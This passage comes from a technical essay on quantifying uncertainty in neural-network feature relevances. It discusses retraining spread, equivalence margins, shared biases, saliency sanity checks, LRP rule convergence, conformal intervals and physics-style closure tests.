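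By this standard, retraining alone could plausibly explain the 0.001 gap in AUC that Agarwal and colleagues found between using five expert variables and using the full set. However, AUCs this close to 1 may vary less between retrainings than those in the ATLAS study.

Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri (2023), in *Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets*, compared a network that uses quantities designed by physicists with the Particle Transformer, a more flexible network that reads the jet's constituents directly. They trained each on ten bootstrap samples of the data. To judge the gap, they divided it by

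$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

which contains the spreads, not the standard errors. All 12 of their comparisons came out below 3. For example, the gap in AUC for separating top-quark jets from ordinary ones was 2.76 times this uncertainty. With standard errors, it would be about 8.7.

The ratio of 2.76, calculated from the spreads, compares single trainings. If the AUCs are normally distributed, one training of the Particle Transformer would beat one training of the other network about 99.7% of the time. To compare the architectures' average performance, dividing the spreads by √10 would be right if only the seed had varied. But all ten bootstrap samples came from the same original jets, so averaging over them does not remove the uncertainty about whether those jets were representative. The appropriate ratio for new data therefore lies roughly between 2.76 and 8.7. Separating the effect of the seed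 from that of the data would narrow this range.

Furuichi and colleagues also found that the Particle Transformer varied much more between trainings than their own network, up to about ten times as much when the task was to tell two simulation programs apart. Comparing two architectures therefore requires a test that allows unequal spreads, such as Welch's t-test, which uses the formula in the second row of the table at the start of this section.

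Kumari and Sarkar (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z'→tt̄ Search*, trained six neural networks with three seeds each and a set of boosted trees once. The three transformers, which use attention to relate the particles in a jet, outperformed the other classifiers with every seed, but some of them swapped places with each other. Kumari and Sarkar therefore base their conclusions on the groups and advise caution about the order within them, which is about as much as three seeds can support. The same approach would suit relevances that fall into clear tiers.

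### Ties and differences that matter

A high p-value does not show that two features are equally relevant. With four copies, the interval for A minus B ran from −0.07 to 0.23, so the features could be equally relevant or A could be much more relevant. Reporting a tie requires a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter to the reader in practice. If the margin is 0.05, the possible conclusions are as follows.

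| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.07 to 0.23 (4 copies) | Undecided |
| 0.03 to 0.13 (16 copies) | A is higher, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.05 to 0.11 (41 copies) | A is higher by enough to matter |
| −0.04 to 0.03 (another pair) | A tie for practical purposes |

The first three rows assume that the mean difference stays at 0.08 and its spread at 0.095. The last row is slightly stricter than the usual test for a tie, the equivalence test, which requires only the 90% interval to lie inside the margin. With a spread of 0.095, passing the equivalence test takes at least 12 copies, even if the observed difference is zero.

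Caraker and colleagues suggest identifying the features in a correlated group, reporting how often their order flips and what their total relevance is, and telling readers to treat them as interchangeable. This wording is useful, but their workflow applies it to pairs that fail the Z-test, and a pair can fail because there are too few copies. "Undecided with five copies" would be more accurate until an equivalence test supports a tie. The group's total relevance needs its own error bar, calculated after adding the features' relevances within each copy.

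Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results. In another experiment, Bin Zaqy and Bent compared three ways of training a network to tell the time of day from photographs of plants, with ten copies of each. The 90% intervals for the differences in error all lay within a margin of ±0.02 hours (72 seconds), which would count as equivalence. But they had chosen this margin after looking at the data, and one interval reached 0.0198 hours. With a margin of 0.01 hours, none of the three comparisons would have shown equivalence. They therefore label the result exploratory.

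How large a difference must be to be meaningful depends on how it will be used. For someone choosing which variables to measure, a gap of 0.08 in relevance matters only if dropping the lower-ranked variable reduces accuracy less than dropping the higher-ranked one. They can check this by retraining the network without each variable in turn, but not from the relevances alone.

The choice of measure can also hide a difference that matters. Kumari and Sarkar simulated a search for a new heavy particle and calculated how strongly its signal would stand out from the background. When the classifiers rejected 90% of background jets, the best transformer gave a signal 1.3 times as significant as the boosted trees. At 99.9% rejection, the ratio was 3.3. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so a modest gap in AUC can hide a large gap at the threshold a search uses.

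## What the spread leaves out, and how to test for it

The intervals and tests described so far rely on variation between copies, so they miss errors that all the copies share. Training more copies narrows the error bar but does not reduce the shared error.

### Three parts of the error

We can write the average relevance over M copies as

$$\bar R=R^*+b+d+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m$$

Here $R^*$ is the true relevance, b is a bias shared by every ensemble built in this way, d is the effect of the particular dataset, and $e_m$ is the seed noise in copy m. If d and $e_m$ vary independently around zero with standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is

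$$\sqrt{b^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2/M}$$

Only the error from seed noise shrinks as M, the number of retrained copies, grows. Suppose the bias is 0.10, the data effect 0.04 and the seed noise 0.06. Increasing M from 4 to 100 then cuts the standard error from 0.030 to 0.006, but the total error only from 0.112 to 0.108.

| Copies | Standard error | Total error | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors contains the true value | The same, if there were no bias |
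|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.112 | 20% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.109 | 8% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.108 | 1% | 23% |

The last two columns assume normal distributions and a known $\sigma_e$. The nominal 95% interval contains the true value less and less often as it narrows, because it is centered on the wrong value.

Which error terms matter depends on the claim. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from scientific inquiry, which uses the model to learn about the process that produced the data. If the claim is only about what this explainer reports for this training procedure on this dataset, then b and d are zero by definition and the standard error is the whole error. A claim about borrowers or jets in general is subject to all three error terms. Resampling the training data gives an estimate of the data effect but cannot reveal the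 bias.

### Errors that every copy shares

Some of the bias comes from the architecture. In the jet study's image networks, for example, no copy could respond to a detail smaller than one pixel of the 16 × 16 grid. Faulty data also bias every copy. If one branch of a bank recorded late payments as defaults, the branch would become relevant in every copy, and the copies might agree closely about it. Similarly, if the simulator PYTHIA produced too many particles in quark jets, every copy would learn to rely on particle counts in a way that fails for real jets.

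The explainer's settings also affect all copies together. Suppose a linear network gives income, measured in thousands, a weight of 0.01, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. Integrated Gradients multiplies the weight by the difference between the applicant's income and a reference income. The relevance of income is 0.50 with a reference of zero and 0.05 with a reference of 45 thousand, the average income. The choice of reference changes the relevance tenfold but doesn't change the spread between copies as a share of the mean.

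Sarpong and Commey list five such choices and the failures they commonly cause:

| Choice | Common failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Altering inputs in unrealistic ways | Implausible explanations | SHAP, LIME |
| Reference input | Results that depend on the reference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Using slopes where the output has leveled off | Missing important inputs | Gradients |
| Changing the rules of the backward pass | Insensitivity to the trained weights | Guided backpropagation |
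| Random sampling | Unstable results | LIME, sampled SHAP |

Only the last failure consists of variation, so it is the only one that the spread can be expected to measure.

LRP also requires a choice of rule. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with uneven gray backgrounds. The network was 91% accurate on new images, but the pixels that the plain rule ranked highest matched the digits poorly. They attribute this to division by sums close to zero. Such errors probably show up in the spread, because different neurons have sums close to zero in different copies. The usual remedies add constants such as ε, α and β, but the effect of choosing their values is common to all the copies, so the spread leaves it out. Nyiri and Gibaru's own rule has no constants to tune because it divides by the number of inputs to a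 neuron, but it conserves relevance only up to a factor.

### When a small spread is a bad sign

An explainer that ignored the network's weights would give the same relevances for every copy, so its spread would be zero even though its explanations contained nothing about what the network had learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, is one example. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks strikingly similar to the maps from some popular explainers.

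"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or in more and more layers starting from the output, and checks whether the explanation changes. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, with over 95% accuracy on the training data and no better than chance on new data. It then compares this network's explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

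Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the top layers were random, and after training on shuffled labels it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. (A later study, described below, found a bug that had made these maps look unchanged even when the early layers were random, but confirmed the failure for later layers.)

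For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to zero almost immediately when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed high when they used absolute values. To see why, suppose three inputs have values of 4, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by trained weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3 gives relevances of 2.0, −0.8 and 0. Random weights of −0.6, 0.7 and −0.9 give −2.4, 0.7 and 0. Both nonzero relevances change sign, but the ranking by absolute relevance stays the same because it depends mostly on the input values.

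This matters for the jet study, which averaged absolute relevances. Its artificial images contain 20 particles in 256 pixels, so at least 236 pixels are empty and get no relevance from any copy of the network, trained or not. The expert variables, which are scaled from 0 to 1, have a similar problem. In a network with random weights, a variable that averages 0.8 would tend to get about eight times the absolute relevance of one that averages 0.1. This effect cannot fully explain the ranking of the artificial jets' variables, since the uninformative radii scored very low, but the longer ranking for simulated jets had no such check.

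#### Why some LRP rules ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the problem to rules that pass back only positive shares of relevance. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up.

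| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

After four layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. The layers above can then change the map's overall size or sign but not its pattern. Negative shares can prevent convergence, and the plain LRP rule, which has them, does not converge.

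They measured the effect by starting the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and calculating the cosine similarity of the results. For every modified rule they tested except DeepLIFT and the plain LRP rule, the similarity reached at least 0.99 in at least one network. With α = 1 and β = 0, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. In one photograph, the explanation for "Persian cat" was nearly identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel."

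Sixt and colleagues also tested a mixture of rules similar to the jet study's, but with the plain rule instead of the epsilon rule in the final layers. In the VGG-16 network, the maps responded to random weights only through local changes in scale. The final layers could make a region of the image brighter or darker, but not change which details stood out within it. In ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem.

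The convergence problem therefore affects the jet study's variant only partly, mostly in how relevance is distributed among the image's pixels. The relevances of the expert variables pass only through the epsilon rule, which behaves much like gradient times input and does depend on the later layers. The image's total relevance also depends on those layers, because the convolutional layers mainly redistribute what they receive from above. Agarwal and colleagues show maps for single jets in which the relevance gathers around the second subjet, but the bright pixels are there too, so these maps are weak evidence that the network learned to use that region. The recurrent networks used the epsilon rule throughout and should not have the problem. These conclusions are inferences from other networks, since the jet study did not include a test with random weights.

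#### Later replies

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a good explanation should depend on the weights, but argue that these tests are a poor way to rank explainers. One reason is that an explainer that produced only random noise would appear highly sensitive to the weights, because two maps of noise have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why they pass the tests.

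The other reason is that randomizing the weights in the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier built on top of them can use it, so a correct explanation must give it little relevance both before and after randomization. Some similarity between the two explanations is therefore legitimate. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions in order of relevance, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were better than gradients or Integrated Gradients at identifying the regions that affected the prediction.

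In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) found a similar trade-off for networks that infer the decade from a map of global temperatures. LRP, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were good at finding the inputs that affected the prediction but did worse on randomization tests, while gradients and their smoothed versions did the opposite.

A more recent theory explains the insensitivity without treating it as a defect. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove that for a random network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, guided backpropagation, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, and similar methods approximately reproduce the input. They conclude that these maps show what information from the input the network uses, and are not scores for the inputs. That may be a reasonable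 way to read a single map, but an error bar describes the uncertainty of a score. If the maps from retrained networks all reproduce the input, they will agree whether or not the networks learned the same thing.

### Do intervals from one dataset reach their stated coverage?

Marx and colleagues tested coverage in a case where the true relevances were known. They created 100 linear models with random weights for three inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.99, and generated 100 examples from each. For the simplest interval, they refit a model 100 times on subsamples of the data and took the range of its SHAP-based importances. They compared this with three methods of their own, aiming for 95% coverage.

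| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The refitted models varied too little, probably because all the subsamples came from the same 100 examples and because the fits used a penalty on squared weights, which pushes correlated inputs toward equal shares regardless of their true shares. Changing only the seed would have given an interval of zero width, because this kind of model has a single best solution and all the copies would have been identical. The 51% does not carry over to neural networks, whose results do vary with the seed, but it shows that we can't assume refitting on one dataset gives valid intervals.

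The frequentist method finds the lowest and highest importance among all models whose training error is close to the best. It makes no assumption about which models are likely, and its intervals were about four times as wide as necessary. The Bayesian method draws models from the posterior, the distribution of plausible models given the data. Neural networks rarely allow this to be done exactly.

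#### Conformal intervals

The conformal method needs only a prior, a distribution from which to draw possible true models:

1. Train a model on the real data and explain it.
2. Draw a "true" model from the prior and use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a model on these labels and measure the distance between its explanation and that of the "true" model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times, and sort the distances.
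5. For 95% coverage, take the 96th smallest of the 100 distances and add it to and subtract it from the explanation of the real model.

If that distance is 0.12 and income has a relevance of 0.36, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.48. Unlike the spread, the interval includes errors that recur in every training run, because the method compares each trained model with a known answer. The training step could train an ensemble instead of a single network, but 100 repetitions with four copies each would take 400 training runs.

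The guarantee holds on average over the prior, so it depends on the prior being reasonable. When Marx and colleagues generated true models with weights averaging 1 while the methods assumed an average of 0, the Bayesian intervals' coverage fell to 75%. The conformal intervals were conservative, with 99% coverage.

It is hard to say what a reasonable prior is for neural networks. Marx and colleagues drew random weights from normal distributions, but a function produced by random weights may be much easier or harder to learn than the real function. On handwritten digits, their intervals shrank to almost nothing with 10,000 training examples, and Marx and colleagues say this may reflect the importance of the prior. The method also applies the same explainer to the true and the trained model, so it cannot reveal a bad explainer.

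### Combining explainers

Combining several explainers may reduce the bias of any one of them. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a paper from an April 2026 conference, Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined ten explainers to find the 20 most important patches of an image. They used simple averaging and four voting methods, such as the Borda count, in which each explainer gives points to patches according to their rank. They then masked the chosen patches and measured the network's accuracy, where lower accuracy indicates a better choice of patches.

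| Method | General photographs, all ten explainers | General photographs, selected explainers | Skin images, all ten explainers | Skin images, selected explainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
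| Kemeny–Young method | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Combining all ten explainers was often worse than using the best one. The voting methods assume that each ranking is an independent, noisy version of one correct ranking, with larger errors exponentially less likely. When Xu and colleagues kept only top explainers that roughly fitted this noise model, every voting method beat the best single explainer on this measure. They attribute the gain to satisfying the assumption, but dropping the poor explainers could have had the same effect. On another measure, based on how often masking changed the predicted label, the best single explainer did better on the general photographs (0.34, compared with 0.37 to 0.43 for the selected combinations, where lower is better).

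They also tested the independence assumption by training models on separate parts of the data. The combined explanations were not meaningfully better or worse than when every model was trained on the same data. This test measured how well the top patches predict the effect of masking, so it does not show that the effect of changing the training data is small enough to leave out of an error bar.

Agreement between two explanation methods is informative only if they could have disagreed. In many networks, the plain LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so if both rank income first, the second result adds no evidence. Agreement between LRP and a method that masks inputs and measures the change in output is better evidence, because the two can fail for different reasons. But both still describe the same network, so if it learned errors from faulty labels, both explanations will reflect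 those errors.

Disagreement between two explainers is also hard to interpret, because one may be faulty or they may be comparing the prediction with different references. The spread between explainers therefore isn't a standard error, and adding more methods from the same family would make it look smaller without reducing any bias.

### Six tests

The tests below run from artificial data, where the answer is known, to checks on the final networks.

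| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Data with known relevant inputs | An input that determines the label ranks below one that does not |
| A pure-noise input | A real input scores no higher than the noise |
| Fresh datasets | The intervals contain the true value less often than they should |
| Random weights | Explanations of trained and random networks are about as similar as those of two trained copies |
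| A second explainer | The main conclusion changes |
| Removing inputs | Removing top-ranked inputs affects predictions no more than removing random ones |

#### Known answers and noise inputs

The artificial jets are an example of the first test, since only z and θ differed between the classes. A failed test doesn't show whether the network or the explainer is at fault. The network may have learned to use a correlated substitute, as the recurrent network did with the particles' momentum fractions, in which case the explanation is correct. Bommer and colleagues note that an exact answer requires either perfect knowledge of how the network uses its inputs or a specially constructed network. The simplest option is a linear network with hand-set weights, because any difference between the explanation and weight times value, after allowing for the reference, comes from the explainer.

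A noise input gives the chart a baseline, which is especially useful for absolute relevances because they never average to zero. Shuffling a column of real data, such as income, gives a noise input with the same range of values but no connection to the label. If shuffled income has a mean absolute relevance of 0.05 in the retrained copies, a score of 0.06 for real income is barely above noise. Several shuffled columns make the comparison more precise. With 19 of them, real income would outscore them all only one time in 20 if it had no connection to the label or the other inputs. The extra columns give the network more chances to overfit, so it is worth checking that its accuracy hasn't dropped.

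#### Fresh datasets: the example of closure tests

Particle physicists have developed the third test furthest. The NNPDF collaboration uses ensembles of neural networks to estimate parton distribution functions, which describe how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. The collaboration trains each network on a replica of the experimental data with random errors added, so the ensemble's spread includes measurement error as well as seed noise.

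Nobody knows the true distributions, so the collaboration checks its method with a closure test. It takes an existing set of distributions as the truth, calculates what the experiments would have measured, and runs the full fitting procedure on these artificial data. For a version called NNPDF3.0, it generated about 4,000 artificial data points, as many as in the real fit, according to the review *Parton distribution functions* (2020). For NNPDF4.0, the truth was a single network drawn at random from an earlier fit to real data, as *Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (2021) describes, and the collaboration set aside some of the artificial data for testing.

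The tests have three levels. At level 0 the artificial data contain no errors, so any remaining spread comes from the networks' freedom to differ between and beyond the data points. Level 1 adds one set of measurement errors, which all the networks share. Level 2 also gives each network its own replica of the data, as in a real fit. Comparing the levels shows how much each source contributes to the spread.

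The physicists then repeat the level 2 test with new artificial data. *Global analyses of helicity-dependent parton distribution functions* (2026) states the criterion for success: the truth should lie within the 68% interval in 68% of the repetitions. A related measure compares the actual errors with the reported uncertainties. For a single quantity and L repetitions, it is

$$R_b=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\hat f_l-f}{\sigma_l}\right)^2}$$

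where f is the truth, $\hat f_l$ is the estimate from repetition l and $\sigma_l$ is its reported uncertainty. *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026) gives 1 as the expected value for faithful uncertainties. In the example at the start of this section, using the standard error as the uncertainty would give about 3.7 with four copies and 18 with 100.

Repetition also reveals biases that are too small to see in one test. *A Determination of α_s(m_Z) at aN^3LO_QCD⊗NLO_QED Accuracy from a Global PDF Analysis* (2025) applied closure tests to its estimate of the strength of the strong nuclear force. It averaged the estimates over many "runs of the universe," which divides their random error by the square root of the number of runs. This exposed two possible sources of bias, in the treatment of certain measurement errors and in a requirement that some quantities be positive.

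In a closure test for relevances, we could train one network on the real data, treat it as the truth, and compute its relevances. We would then draw new labels from its predicted probabilities, train an ensemble on them from scratch, and check whether the intervals contain the first network's relevances. Each repetition should use new labels and, if possible, new inputs. This resembles the conformal method, but uses a trained network instead of a random one. Training on the exact probabilities instead of sampled labels would correspond to level 0, and would show how much of the spread comes from inputs that can substitute for each other.

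Twenty repetitions with four copies each require 80 training runs. If the true coverage is 95%, the chance of four or more misses in 20 is less than 2%, so that many misses would be strong evidence of a problem. With the data effect and seed noise from the earlier example, the average over 20 ensembles would have a standard error of 0.011, so a bias of 0.10 from the training procedure would be easy to see.

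The limits of closure tests apply here too. *Towards closure testing of parton determinations* (2013) described them as an environment without inconsistent data or misjudged measurement errors, so they cannot show how a method performs with either. *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data* (2025) addresses this by giving the fit the wrong uncertainties for some of the artificial data. The NNPDF method remained accurate when the inconsistencies were moderate. The equivalent test for relevances would be to corrupt some of the labels and see whether the intervals still contain the true values.

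Passing a closure test doesn't establish that the answer is unique either, as *Neural Network Representation of Generalized Parton Distributions (NNGPD)* (2026) points out about its own test. Other functions may fit the same information. The same explainer also produces both the true and the estimated relevances, so an explainer that ignored the network's weights would pass with perfect coverage.

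#### Random weights and a second explainer

To detect such an explainer, we can compare the average similarity of its explanations between pairs of trained copies with the average similarity between trained copies and networks with random weights. Both averages should be computed from the same quantity the final chart shows, using absolute values if the chart does.

| Similarity of trained copies | Similarity of trained and random networks | Interpretation |
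|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | The copies agree because of what they learned |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | The agreement comes mostly from the inputs, the architecture or the explainer |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | The explainer is noisy, or the copies learned different things |

The third row addresses Binder and colleagues' objection, because an explainer that produces noise passes the randomization test but has a large spread between trained copies. Randomizing every layer also avoids the legitimate similarity caused by leaving lower layers intact. Some similarity can remain because the architecture and input are the same, so no single threshold works in every case. If the result is unclear, it also helps to train a few copies on shuffled labels.

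The second explainer should work on a different principle and run on the same copies. We can then calculate the difference between two inputs' relevances in each copy under both methods. If income ranks above age with LRP but not with masking, we should report that the ranking holds only for LRP, however small the error bar on the difference.

#### Removing inputs

The last test checks whether the predictions depend on the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Running it on every copy gives an error bar for the effect of removing those inputs. Replacing an input with a fixed value is quick, but it can create examples unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the unfamiliar example instead of the missing information. The alternative is to remove the inputs from the training data as well and train new networks. For images, this test is called *RemOve And Retrain*.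 In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), a passing result is a steep fall in accuracy as more of the top-ranked pixels are removed.

Retraining tests whether the information is available elsewhere, which is a slightly different question. If a file lists income twice, deleting one entry has no effect on the new networks' accuracy, even if every original network relied heavily on that entry. Removing correlated inputs as a group avoids this problem. The retraining test also misses some faults. According to Sixt and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on it, both worse than a random ranking, although only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers.
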